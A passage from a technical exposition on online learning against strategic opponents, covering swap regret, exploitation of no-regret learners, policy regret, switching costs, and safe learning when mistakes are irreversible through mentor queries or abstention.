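| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 500 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −500 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | 9,000 | 0 |

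After 5,000 rounds of Top, the totals for the learner's three actions are 500 for Left, −5,000 for Mid and 0 for Right. Each round of Bottom takes 1 from Left and adds 1 to Mid. Left loses its lead after 500 of these rounds, and Right takes over because Mid is still at −4,500. Mid catches up with Right only in the last round.

The opponent earns 9,000 in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. The learner earns 0. Always playing Mid or Right would also have earned it 0, and always playing Left would have earned it −4,500, so its external regret is 0.

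In the last 4,500 rounds, the learner nevertheless played Right against Bottom and got nothing, when Mid would have earned 1 each time. External regret does not capture this loss because its comparator must play the same action in all 10,000 rounds. Always playing Mid would have gained 4,500 in the rounds where the learner played Right but lost 4,500 in the rounds where it played Left, for a net gain of zero.

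*Swap regret* counts these rounds separately. It is the gain the learner would have made by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with its best substitute. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, give the example of a client who complains that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". The learner's best rule here is to keep Left and replace Right with Mid, so its swap regret is 4,500.

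A smoother learner does only slightly better. If Hedge plays this game with its learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, the opponent's plan still earns him about 7,850 in expectation. He gets less than the 9,000 mainly because Hedge takes a few hundred rounds at the start to settle on Left. He doesn't need to watch the learner, since he can fix all his moves beforehand. Policy regret would therefore not reveal the problem, since it equals external regret when the opponent never reacts.

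Continuing to play Right looks foolish only to someone who knows the opponent's plan. Braverman and colleagues make the same point about their buyer, who can't tell whether high prices are the new norm or an anomaly. Fixed Share would defeat this plan because the 5,000 rounds of Top would soon stop affecting its choices, but its guarantees don't limit swap regret.

### When the opponent gains nothing extra

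Deng and colleagues identify three cases in which the opponent's average payoff can't exceed his Stackelberg value by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

**Constant-sum games.** If the two payoffs always add up to the same number, any no-regret learner is safe, by the same argument that gave Hedge its guarantee in zero-sum games. The example of the guard with ten doors is a constant-sum game.

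**Learners with two actions.** Two actions allow three swap rules: always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two. External regret covers the first two rules. The gain from the third is exactly the sum of their gains, so it is small too. An exploitable no-regret learner therefore needs at least three actions.

**Learners with no swap regret.** In any game, an opponent can average at most about his Stackelberg value against a learner with almost no swap regret. Take all the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$, and let $\alpha$ be the opponent's average mixture of moves over those rounds. Then $b$ must be close to a best response to $\alpha$, since otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by replacing it. The opponent could have received the same response by publicly committing to $\alpha$, so his average payoff in those rounds is at most about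 his Stackelberg value. The same bound holds for every other action the learner uses, and therefore for the whole game. The opponent's plan above violates the best-response condition because he plays Bottom throughout the rounds in which the learner plays Right, and Right is not a best response to Bottom.

The result limits what the opponent earns but doesn't ensure that the learner does well. A game can have a Stackelberg equilibrium that is poor for the learner, and eliminating swap regret won't change that.

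### Building a learner with no swap regret

With ten actions there are ten billion ways to assign a replacement to every action. Blum and Mansour found a way to compete with all of them using only ten ordinary no-regret learners. They run one copy of an algorithm such as Hedge for each action, and copy $i$ learns what to play in place of action $i$. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every copy $i$ recommends a probability $q_t(i,j)$ for each action $j$.
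2. The learner finds probabilities $p_t$ that satisfy $p_t(j)=\sum_i p_t(i)\,q_t(i,j)$ for every $j$.
3. It draws an action from $p_t$ and observes the loss of every action.
4. It gives copy $i$ these losses multiplied by $p_t(i)$, and every copy updates.

The probabilities in step 2 form a *stationary distribution*. If we draw an action from $p_t$ and then draw its replacement from that action's copy, the replacement also has distribution $p_t$. Suppose there are two actions, where copy 1 switches from action 1 to action 2 with probability 0.1, and copy 2 switches from action 2 to action 1 with probability 0.3. The stationary distribution is 0.75 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, because a probability of 0.075 then moves in each direction. Such a distribution always exists and is easy to compute.

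The proof takes only a few lines. Let $R_i$ be the regret bound of copy $i$ on the losses it receives. Then for every action $j$,

$$\sum_t p_t(i)\sum_k q_t(i,k)\,\ell_t(k)\;\le\;\sum_t p_t(i)\,\ell_t(j)+R_i.$$

Let $F$ be any rule that replaces each action $i$ with $F(i)$. Set $j=F(i)$ and add up the inequality over all copies. By step 2, the left sides add up to the learner's own expected loss, so

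$$\sum_t\sum_k p_t(k)\,\ell_t(k)\;\le\;\sum_t\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(F(i))+\sum_i R_i.$$

The double sum on the right is the loss the learner would have had by following $F$, so the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

In the three-action game, the copy for Right gets little data from the rounds when the opponent plays Top, because the learner seldom plays Right in those rounds. When the opponent switches to Bottom and the learner moves to Right, this copy needs only a few hundred rounds to learn that Mid is better. The opponent would lose about 8,000 if he stuck to his plan. The learner adapts without modeling the opponent or detecting the manipulation.

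Blum and Mansour prove that the swap regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. If all the copies run Hedge with the same learning rate, the proof of Hedge's bound also gives the constant. Copy $i$'s losses lie between 0 and $p_t(i)$, so the price per round in that proof falls from $\eta/8$ to $\eta\,p_t(i)^2/8$. The squares add up to at most 1 over all copies. The total is therefore at most

$$\frac{K\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}\;=\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,TK\ln K}\quad\text{at}\quad\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8K\ln K}{T}}.$$

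For ten doors and 10,000 nights, this bound is about 339, compared with 107 for Hedge's external regret. In general, the bound is $\sqrt K$ times larger, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes $K$ times as many rounds, which is practical for ten actions but not for a million.

The method also works under bandit feedback, but the regret bound is larger. Blum and Mansour give a bound of order $K\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ for this setting and cite a later improvement by Gilles Stoltz to $K\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For the guard, the improved bound is about 1,500 without its constant, or 0.15 a night.

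Swap regret also matters when several learners face each other, as in Blum and Mansour's example of drivers whose travel times depend on each other's routes. If every player has low swap regret, the record of their joint play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a pattern of play that a mediator could produce by privately recommending an action to each player, where no player could gain by disobeying. Low external regret guarantees only a weaker condition, that no player could gain by ignoring the recommendations and always playing the same action.

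### Algorithms for very long lists of actions

Blum and Mansour asked whether a learner could avoid the factor of $K$. They had proved that an adaptive opponent can force swap regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$ when regret is measured on the actions the learner draws, but their proof left open whether a learner could do better when regret is measured on the learner's probabilities. Two groups independently found nearly the same answer in 2023. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called TreeSwap, which takes any no-regret algorithm whose average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ after $M$ rounds and runs copies of it at $d$ different speeds for $M^d$ rounds.

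With $M=100$ and $d=3$, the game lasts a million rounds. A slow copy runs throughout and updates every 10,000 rounds. A medium copy updates every 100 rounds and restarts from scratch every 10,000. A fast copy updates every round and restarts from scratch every 100. The slow and medium copies update using the average payoffs since their last update. In each round, the learner plays an equal mixture of what the three current copies recommend.

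This works because a slow copy repeats each recommendation for a long block of rounds. Replacing that recommendation can earn at most what the best fixed action earns in that block. The next faster copy has low regret against that action over the same block, so it already earns nearly as much. The gain from swapping at each speed is therefore at most about the next faster copy's payoff minus the slower copy's. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, these differences sum to at most about 1, because the intermediate payoffs cancel. The mixture gives each of the $d$ speeds equal weight, so the average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon+1/d$.

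The number of actions enters only through $M$, which for Hedge grows like $\ln K$. But reducing the $1/d$ term means making the game exponentially longer. Using Hedge's bound for a billion actions, we can compare how many rounds each method needs:

| Target for average swap regret | TreeSwap | One copy per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 52 million | about 41 billion |
| 0.1 | about $10^{55}$ | about 1 trillion |

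TreeSwap wins easily at the loose target, which is too weak to protect anyone much, and at the tighter target it is hopeless.

*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) achieves an average swap regret of $\varepsilon$ within $(\ln K/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. Both papers prove that, up to logarithmic factors, any algorithm needs either about $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds or a number exponential in some power of $1/\varepsilon$, even against an oblivious opponent.

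The main benefits so far are theoretical. Dagan and colleagues show that if no-regret learning is possible in a game, even one with infinitely many actions, then the game has approximate correlated equilibria. Both groups can also compute such equilibria for games with long sequences of moves, at any fixed accuracy, in time polynomial in the size of the game. Researchers had often suspected this was intractable, because every complete plan for such a game counts as one action. Under bandit feedback, Dagan and colleagues reduce the number of rounds needed for a fixed target to roughly $K$, up to logarithmic factors.

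### Why low swap regret is also necessary

Low swap regret is hard to achieve, but *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that no weaker guarantee limits opponents to the Stackelberg value in every game. If a learner has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent can earn $R/2$ more than his Stackelberg value over the $T$ rounds.

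They build the game from the learner's own failure. Let $r_t(j)$ be the payoff of action $j$ in round $t$ of the bad sequence, and let $F$ be the replacement rule that would have gained the learner $R$. The opponent has one move for each round of the sequence. If he plays move $t$ and the learner plays $j$, the learner gets $r_t(j)$ and the opponent gets

$$\tfrac12\bigl(r_t(F(j))-r_t(j)\bigr),$$

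which is half of what the learner forgoes by not following $F$. If the opponent plays his moves in order, the learner sees the bad sequence, makes the same choices as before, and hands him $R/2$ in total. Committing to a fixed mixture would earn him nothing, because a learner that plays a best response forgoes nothing by not following $F$. The Stackelberg value is therefore at most 0. Mansour and colleagues then reduce the opponent's moves from $T$ to $2^K$, so that a single game can work for every length.

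Together with the result of Deng and colleagues, this settles which learners are safe in all games of this kind. But a game that rewards the opponent for the learner's mistakes is artificial. A learner with high swap regret might never meet an opponent with those interests, and designers who know the game can often find a less demanding defence. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, mention a no-regret bidding algorithm for first-price auctions that also withstands a strategic seller.

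### How hard it is to exploit a learner well

Top and then Bottom is an easy plan to find in a game with six cells, but finding the best plan in a large game is harder. Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's task as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on the running totals of its $K$ actions, so the opponent can treat those totals as a position in $K$-dimensional space, which each of his moves shifts in a known direction. The space divides into $K$ regions, one for each possible leading action, and the region determines what the learner plays. In the example, the opponent moves deep into Left's region, crosses into Right's and stops exactly on the border with Mid's.

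The opponent never gains by changing direction within a region, because moving in the average direction leads to the same position with the same payoff. An optimal plan is therefore a list of border crossings. Deng and colleagues conjecture that it either takes at most $K$ steps or repeats a cycle of at most $K$ steps. They did not know whether any algorithm, however slow, can find the best plan.

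Assos and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no opponent running in time polynomial in $T$ can always find a plan against Hedge that comes within $cT$ of the best, for some small constant $c > 0$. Their proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every trip between two cities has length 1 or 2. Even guaranteeing a tour within 0.18% of the shortest is hard in this version, and a near-optimal plan against Hedge would reveal such a tour. An earlier result from 2024 covered only learners that always play the leader, which are not no-regret, and ruled out only fast algorithms that come within a constant of the best total. The new result holds even if Hedge learns very slowly, with a learning rate of $1/T^{0.99}$.

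This gives a learner little protection. The theorem concerns the hardest games, and because $c$ may be tiny, it doesn't rule out an opponent quickly finding a plan that earns most of what is available. Assos and colleagues also list cases where the best plan is easy to compute, including games with two actions on each side and learners with a small bounded memory. In auctions and contracts, other researchers have found efficient, nearly optimal strategies. Designers who worry about exploitation should limit swap regret rather than rely on the opponent's lack of computing power.

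### How much an opponent can extract in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the opponent can't make gains proportional to $T$, but he can still capture some of the learner's regret. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) measured how much he can capture against all follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms with a constant learning rate. Their opponent knows the payoffs and the learner's rule, and his gains above the value of the game can't exceed the learner's regret bound. They found two ways for him to gain a substantial part of that bound.

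One way to exploit the learner is to play an optimal fixed strategy and wait. The learner has to try its inferior actions before it can rule them out, and the opponent profits each time. His total gain is of order $N/\eta$, where $N$ is the number of the learner's actions that are not best responses to his strategy. In the door game $N$ is 0, because an attacker who picks doors evenly makes all ten equally good for the learner, so he gains nothing by waiting.

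The other way is to keep alternating between moves so that the learner always favors the wrong action. In randomly generated games, this almost always gains the opponent an amount of order $\eta T$, divided by a factor that depends on the size of the game. The attacker who goes to the least-watched door each night exploits the guard's lag in a similar way.

A low learning rate thus helps the opponent who waits, and a high one helps the opponent who alternates. The learner's best compromise is a rate of order $1/\sqrt T$, which limits the opponent's extra earnings to order $\sqrt T$. The shape of the regularizer also affects how quickly the opponent who waits collects these earnings. Gradient descent can drop an inferior action completely after finitely many rounds, while Hedge always leaves it a little probability, so he collects the last of them more slowly against Hedge.

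### Private information and other standards for learners

The learner sometimes has private information, such as a buyer's value for the item being sold. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible value of that information isn't enough to protect the learner. In some simple games, an opponent can still get more than the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to $T$.

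In such a game, the learner in effect chooses a complete plan, which names an action for every private signal it might receive. Suppose the guard receives one of seven private tips each evening. He then has ten million plans, and a remedy has to account for replacing one whole plan with another. His action probabilities for each tip don't determine how often he uses each plan, because many mixtures of plans produce the same probabilities. *Polytope swap regret* is the learner's regret under whichever of these mixtures makes it lowest. Mansour and colleagues prove that keeping this regret low limits the opponent to his Stackelberg value.

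They could not prove that it is necessary. They do show that low *linear swap regret*, which allows only replacements that act on the learner's probabilities as a linear transformation, is necessary. But it is not sufficient, so the exact condition for safety lies between the two. They conjecture that this condition is low polytope swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) continues the study of swap regret in games that a simple payoff table can't represent.

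Arunachaleswaran and others studied Pareto-optimal learners in 2024. A learning algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and clearly better against some. This standard is based on what the learner earns, whereas the swap-regret results limit what the opponent earns.

Computation may be the main obstacle to protecting learners with private information. Mansour and colleagues' algorithm for polytope swap regret treats every complete plan as a separate action. For the guard with seven tips, the algorithm's regret bound over 10,000 nights is more than a million, ignoring constants, so it guarantees nothing. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that any algorithm with low polytope swap regret must have an exponential dependence on the number of private signals.

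## Opponents who react, and mistakes that cannot be undone

Swap regret, like external regret, holds the opponent's actual moves fixed, and in some games this reverses the ranking of good and bad play.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the learner faces *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are:

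| Learner's play | Learner earns | Best fixed action against the same opponent moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1,004 | Defect, for 1,004 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | Defect, for 5,000 | 2,000 |

The learner that earns a third as much has no regret, because tit-for-tat defected in 999 rounds and cooperating in those rounds would have earned nothing. The comparison treats those defections as fixed, even though tit-for-tat defected only because the learner did.

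Whatever the opponent plays, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret against always defecting. Any no-regret learner can therefore cooperate in only a vanishing fraction of rounds. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's defections, so the learner's average earnings fall to about 1. Low swap regret doesn't help, because it implies low external regret.

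The guarantee in zero-sum games doesn't have this problem, because the value of the game is the same however the attacker reacts.

### Policy regret

*Policy regret* compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing one action from the start, including the opponent's reactions to that action. If $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the loss in round $t$ after the learner has played $a_1,\dots,a_t$, the policy regret is the expected value of

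$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\;-\;\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting has a policy regret of 1,996 and always cooperating has none, which is the right way round.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against every adaptive opponent. An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can find an action $y$ that the learner will play first with probability at least $1/K$. The opponent sets every loss to 0 in the first round. If the learner played $y$ in that round, the opponent sets every loss to 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every loss stays at 0. The learner's expected loss is then at least $(T-1)/K$, while playing any other action in every round would have given a loss of 0.

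With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the policy regret is at least about 1,000. The ordinary regret is 0, because all ten actions have the same loss in every round. Better feedback or more computation would not help, since the learner makes its mistake before it has any evidence.

An opponent can also do the damage gradually. Arora and colleagues suggest that an opponent facing Exp3 copy the algorithm's calculations and set each action's loss equal to the probability Exp3 currently gives it. Exp3 divides the loss it observes by that probability, so each play adds 1 to the estimated loss of the action played. The actions it plays most often therefore build up the largest estimated losses, which pushes its probabilities towards equality.

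With ten actions, Exp3's expected loss in each round is the sum of the squared action probabilities, which is at least 0.1, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 1,000. A learner that always played the same action would have lost only about 16 in total, because the opponent's copy of Exp3 would have kept lowering that action's probability, and with it the action's loss.

### Holding each action for a block of rounds

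These two opponents remember everything the learner has done. Arora and colleagues get a positive result by limiting that memory. An opponent has memory $m$ if each loss depends only on the learner's current and previous $m$ actions. An oblivious opponent has memory 0, and tit-for-tat has memory 1.

The remedy is to change actions less often. The designers choose a block length $\tau$ and wrap an ordinary bandit algorithm in a simple loop:

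1. Get an action from the algorithm.
2. Play it for $\tau$ rounds.
3. Report the average loss over those rounds to the algorithm, as if it had been a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a block, everything the opponent remembers is the current action. From then on, the learner's losses are exactly those it would have had by playing this action from the start of the game. Only the first $m$ rounds of each block can mislead the learner, which comes to at most $Tm/\tau$ rounds over the whole game. If the underlying algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, even against adaptive opponents, then

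$$\text{policy regret}\;\le\;\tau R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau,$$

provided that $\tau$ is larger than $m$. The last term covers an unfinished block at the end.

With longer blocks, the learner is misled less often but has fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, Arora and colleagues use the bound $R(J)=\sqrt{7JK\ln K}$ and choose $\tau=(7K\ln K)^{-1/3}\,T^{1/3}$. With ten actions and a million rounds, each block lasts about 18 rounds. Against an opponent with memory 1, the policy regret is at most about 109,000, or 0.11 a round. Without blocks, the same formula bounds ordinary regret at about 0.013 a round, so accounting for one round of memory makes the bound more than eight times as large.

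In general, the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$, and it increases with the opponent's memory. With memory 10 and blocks of 18 rounds, the bound is about 0.60 per round. Designers who know the opponent's memory can lengthen the blocks to about 135 rounds and reduce the bound to about 0.22.

Playing in blocks is enough for the learner to sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, without modeling the opponent or planning ahead. With blocks of 18 rounds, a block of cooperation earns an average of at least 2.83 a round, even right after a block of defection. A block of defection averages at most 1.22, because only its first round can earn 5. The learner therefore finds that cooperating earns more, and its average earnings approach 3 as the game gets longer.

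The technique also works with stronger comparators. Arora and colleagues prove similar bounds for comparators that switch actions a limited number of times and for swap regret. They also credit Merhav and colleagues with a 2002 algorithm for the full-information game whose policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ against opponents with bounded memory.

### When changing actions is expensive

Arora and colleagues did not know whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate. Part of the answer came from a simpler problem, in which an oblivious opponent sets the losses and the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action. For example, moving to another door might be as bad for the guard as a break-in. This *switching cost* depends only on the current and previous actions, so the learner in effect faces an opponent with memory 1.

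With full information, some algorithms have regret that still grows like $\sqrt T$ even when it includes switching costs. Under bandit feedback, Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that an opponent can make any learner suffer regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Block play achieves this rate, so it is close to optimal. They also showed that an opponent can force any bandit algorithm with the usual $\sqrt T$ guarantee to switch actions on the order of $T$ times, up to logarithmic factors.

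*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Suppose one of two actions is better by about $T^{-1/3}$ a round. The learner needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches to find out which, and each switch adds to its loss. If it switches much less often, it can't identify the better action and loses about $T^{-1/3}$ a round, which also adds up to $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the actions differ by about 0.01 a round, and the learner loses about 10,000 either way, ignoring constants and logarithms.

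Dekel and colleagues make switching necessary by letting the losses of all actions rise and fall together, with the best action's loss always slightly below the rest. The learner sees only one loss in each round, so it can't tell whether a low loss is due to the action it chose or to a drop in all the losses. It gets useful evidence only by switching actions and comparing the losses before and after.

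Dekel and colleagues build each round's value of the shared movement by adding a random step to the value from a particular earlier round, which they find by changing the last 1 in the round number's binary form to 0. For example, the value in round 180 is the value from round 176 plus a random step. In a game of a million rounds, every value is the sum of at most 20 random steps, so the losses stay between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary random walk would soon leave that range. Each switch also reveals very little. If the movement were independent from round to round, the learner could average it out with very few switches.

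The exact rate took longer to establish. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that it is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\ln^{2/3}(2+T/K)}$$

up to constant factors, unless this exceeds $T$. Simple block play is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within each block and gives more weight to losses observed close to a switch, where the shared movement has had little time to change. For ten actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about five, although the unspecified constants could outweigh it. The result assumes that the opponent fixes the losses in advance, so it doesn't cover opponents like tit-for-tat.

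Opponents with memory 1 can be harder to handle than switching costs. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, proved that such opponents can force policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, even when the learner has full information. In each round, their opponent assigns a loss for the action the learner played in the round before, plus a switching cost. The learner sees the current loss of every action, but all of these losses include the same term for that one past action, so the learner can't tell what loss a different past action would have led to. The result concerns the growth rate, and the explicit lower bound on regret for a million rounds is only about 1.

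### Games with a changing state

Many tasks have a state that the learner's actions change. If the guard can only walk to a neighbouring door between nights, his current door is a state, and tonight's choice limits tomorrow's. Such tasks can be modelled as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the loss and the probabilities of the next state. The usual comparator is the best fixed *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

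In 2009, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour studied processes in which an opponent sets the losses but the rules for moving between states are fixed and known. Their algorithm runs a separate copy of a method like Hedge in each state, and its regret against the best policy grows like $\sqrt T$. As Arora and colleagues note, the algorithm must observe the losses in every state, not just the current one. It also needs the effect of any starting state to fade quickly, so that one bad move can't add much loss for long.

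If the learner sees only the loss it suffers, the problem becomes harder. Dekel and colleagues point out that switching costs are a special case of these processes, in which the state is the learner's last action. Their lower bound on regret, of order $T^{2/3}$, therefore applies here.

An opponent with bounded memory also fits this framework if each possible recent history counts as a state. But ten actions and a memory of six rounds already give a million states. Block play doesn't need to track them because it competes only with fixed actions.

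The difficulty can become extreme in a *Markov game*, where the opponent's moves also affect the next state. Suppose a guard patrols a building with 20 junctions. At each junction he turns left or right and enters a red or blue room. A single secret sequence of turns, the same every night, leads him to the attacker. But the attacker rearranges the passages each night so that the colours look like coin tosses, whether or not the guard is still on the right route.

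One fixed route would catch the attacker every night, but the guard learns only at the end of each night whether he took it. There are 1,048,576 possible routes, and each failure rules out one, so he needs about 524,000 nights on average to find the right one. If he could see each morning how the attacker had arranged the passages, he could trace the route after a single night. This attacker doesn't react to the guard, so the difficulty comes entirely from what the guard can't observe.

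Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that competing with the best policy in hindsight can be this hard when the learner doesn't observe the opponent's actions. Even then, the learner can compete with the value of the game. Liu, Wang and Jin showed in 2022 that a learner can compete with the best policy if it sees the opponent's complete policy after each game and either the opponent or the comparator has a small set of policies. They also showed that the problem is hard if the opponent's policies stay hidden, even when both sets are small.

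### Traps

The opponent in the impossibility proof for policy regret punishes one wrong move forever. The same can happen in the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, where the strategy *grim trigger* cooperates until the learner's first defection and then defects in every later round. A learner that defects once gets 5 for that round and can average at most 1 per round afterwards. But a learner that never defects gets 2 less per round than it could against an opponent who always cooperates, and it can't distinguish that opponent from grim trigger without defecting.

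*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learner can guarantee a good result, whatever its goals, unless it has another source of information.

Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming, often implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. In ordinary online learning, losses are bounded and the comparison takes the learner's situation as given. In Markov decision processes, researchers typically assume that the process restarts regularly or that the learner can reach any state from any other. Some researchers define regret only on the states the learner actually visits. Under that definition, a learner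 that has entered Hell counts as successful, because all its actions are equally bad from then on. Assuming that the opponent has bounded memory is also a recovery assumption, since an opponent who forgets a mistake stops punishing it.

Low average regret is not enough when an error cannot be undone. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one. The total risk across all rounds has to stay small, which is a much stronger requirement than a no-regret guarantee.

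### Asking for help

One way to meet that requirement is to let the learner consult someone who knows what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that sees an input in each round, such as a sensor reading, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the learner never observes these probabilities. The product of the probabilities for the actions taken is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

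The two targets are that total regret and the fraction of rounds in which the learner asks for help both tend to zero as the game gets longer. The second target is needed because a learner could meet the first by always asking for help, without learning anything.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any learner that asks its mentor for help in only a vanishing fraction of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe on some problems, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help with any other. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, for example, the learner has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the learner would make about 450,000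 of them and have roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Their positive result relies on three assumptions:

- **A competent mentor.** The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. But the learner aims only to match the mentor, so a dangerous mentor makes the guarantee worthless.
- **Local generalization.** Following the mentor's advice for a similar input is almost as safe as following the advice for the current one. The difference in risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.
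- **A learnable set of policies.** The learner knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set isn't too flexible. Depending on how inflexible it is, the opponent may choose the inputs freely or only choose probability distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small region.

The algorithm runs Hedge on a list of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random times and uses the answers to update the policies' weights. In every round, it also finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action Hedge now proposes. If that input is too far from the current one, the algorithm asks for help. Otherwise, it follows Hedge.

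Hedge limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. The product of these limits bounds the total risk. If $n$ numbers describe each input, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the inputs and the set of policies.

These rates are reasonable for very simple inputs and weak for anything else. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds they give a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 questions with one-dimensional inputs, and a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 questions with ten-dimensional inputs. An opponent who controls the inputs can also make the learner ask more often by spreading them over a wider area. In ten dimensions, doubling the area's diameter multiplies the corresponding term in the bound by 1,024.

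Most jobs require more than avoiding catastrophe, and the 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards in a process with irreversible moves. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can, using much the same algorithm. The paper defines regret as the difference between the total rewards of the mentor and the learner when each runs separately from the same starting point. Like policy regret, this takes into account how the learner's actions affect the situations it later faces. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the learner's regret is almost $T$.

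The proof uses a bound on the risk of catastrophe to bound the lost reward. A single catastrophe can lose at most the rewards of all $T$ rounds. If the total risk is at most $R$, the expected loss is therefore at most about $TR$, which grows more slowly than $T$ whenever $R$ tends to zero. Both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring other factors. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 with one-dimensional inputs and about 530,000 with ten-dimensional inputs.

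Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, and its bounds grow only slightly slower than $T$ when inputs are complex. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. This requirement matters particularly against an adversary, who can get past the check by making a dangerous situation look familiar.

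The learner in this design can't match the best policy if the mentor is poor, but learners in some other designs can. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the learner eventually does as well as the best policy, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

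### Declining to act when no mentor is available

A learner without a mentor can still be safe if it has a harmless way to do nothing. In each round, the learner in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well for familiar inputs, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. The learner observes the policy's reward only in rounds when it commits.

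Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action, which can be ruinous when mistakes cannot be undone. Liaw and Plaut show that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Caution can also fail. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, committing could be disastrous or consistently beneficial, and the learner can't safely find out which, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

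Their algorithm experiments only where a mistake would be affordable:

1. Define a trusted region of inputs within a distance of $\ln T$ from the most familiar one, and divide it into small cells.
2. Abstain whenever the input falls outside the region.
3. Inside the region, commit unless earlier results in the same cell already show that committing does harm.

For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. It grows slowly with $T$, so the worst possible mistake inside the region does too. If the inputs come independently from any fixed distribution, average regret tends to zero.

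This can take a long time. Even with one-dimensional inputs and constants ignored, the bound stays above 1 per round for more than 20 million rounds. The learner must also know how quickly rewards can change.

The main limitation for adversarial settings is the assumption about where inputs come from. Liaw and Plaut leave worst-case input sequences to future work. An attacker who could choose the inputs might keep them all outside the trusted region. The learner would then avoid catastrophic mistakes but never do its job.

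## Evidence from poker, security and language models

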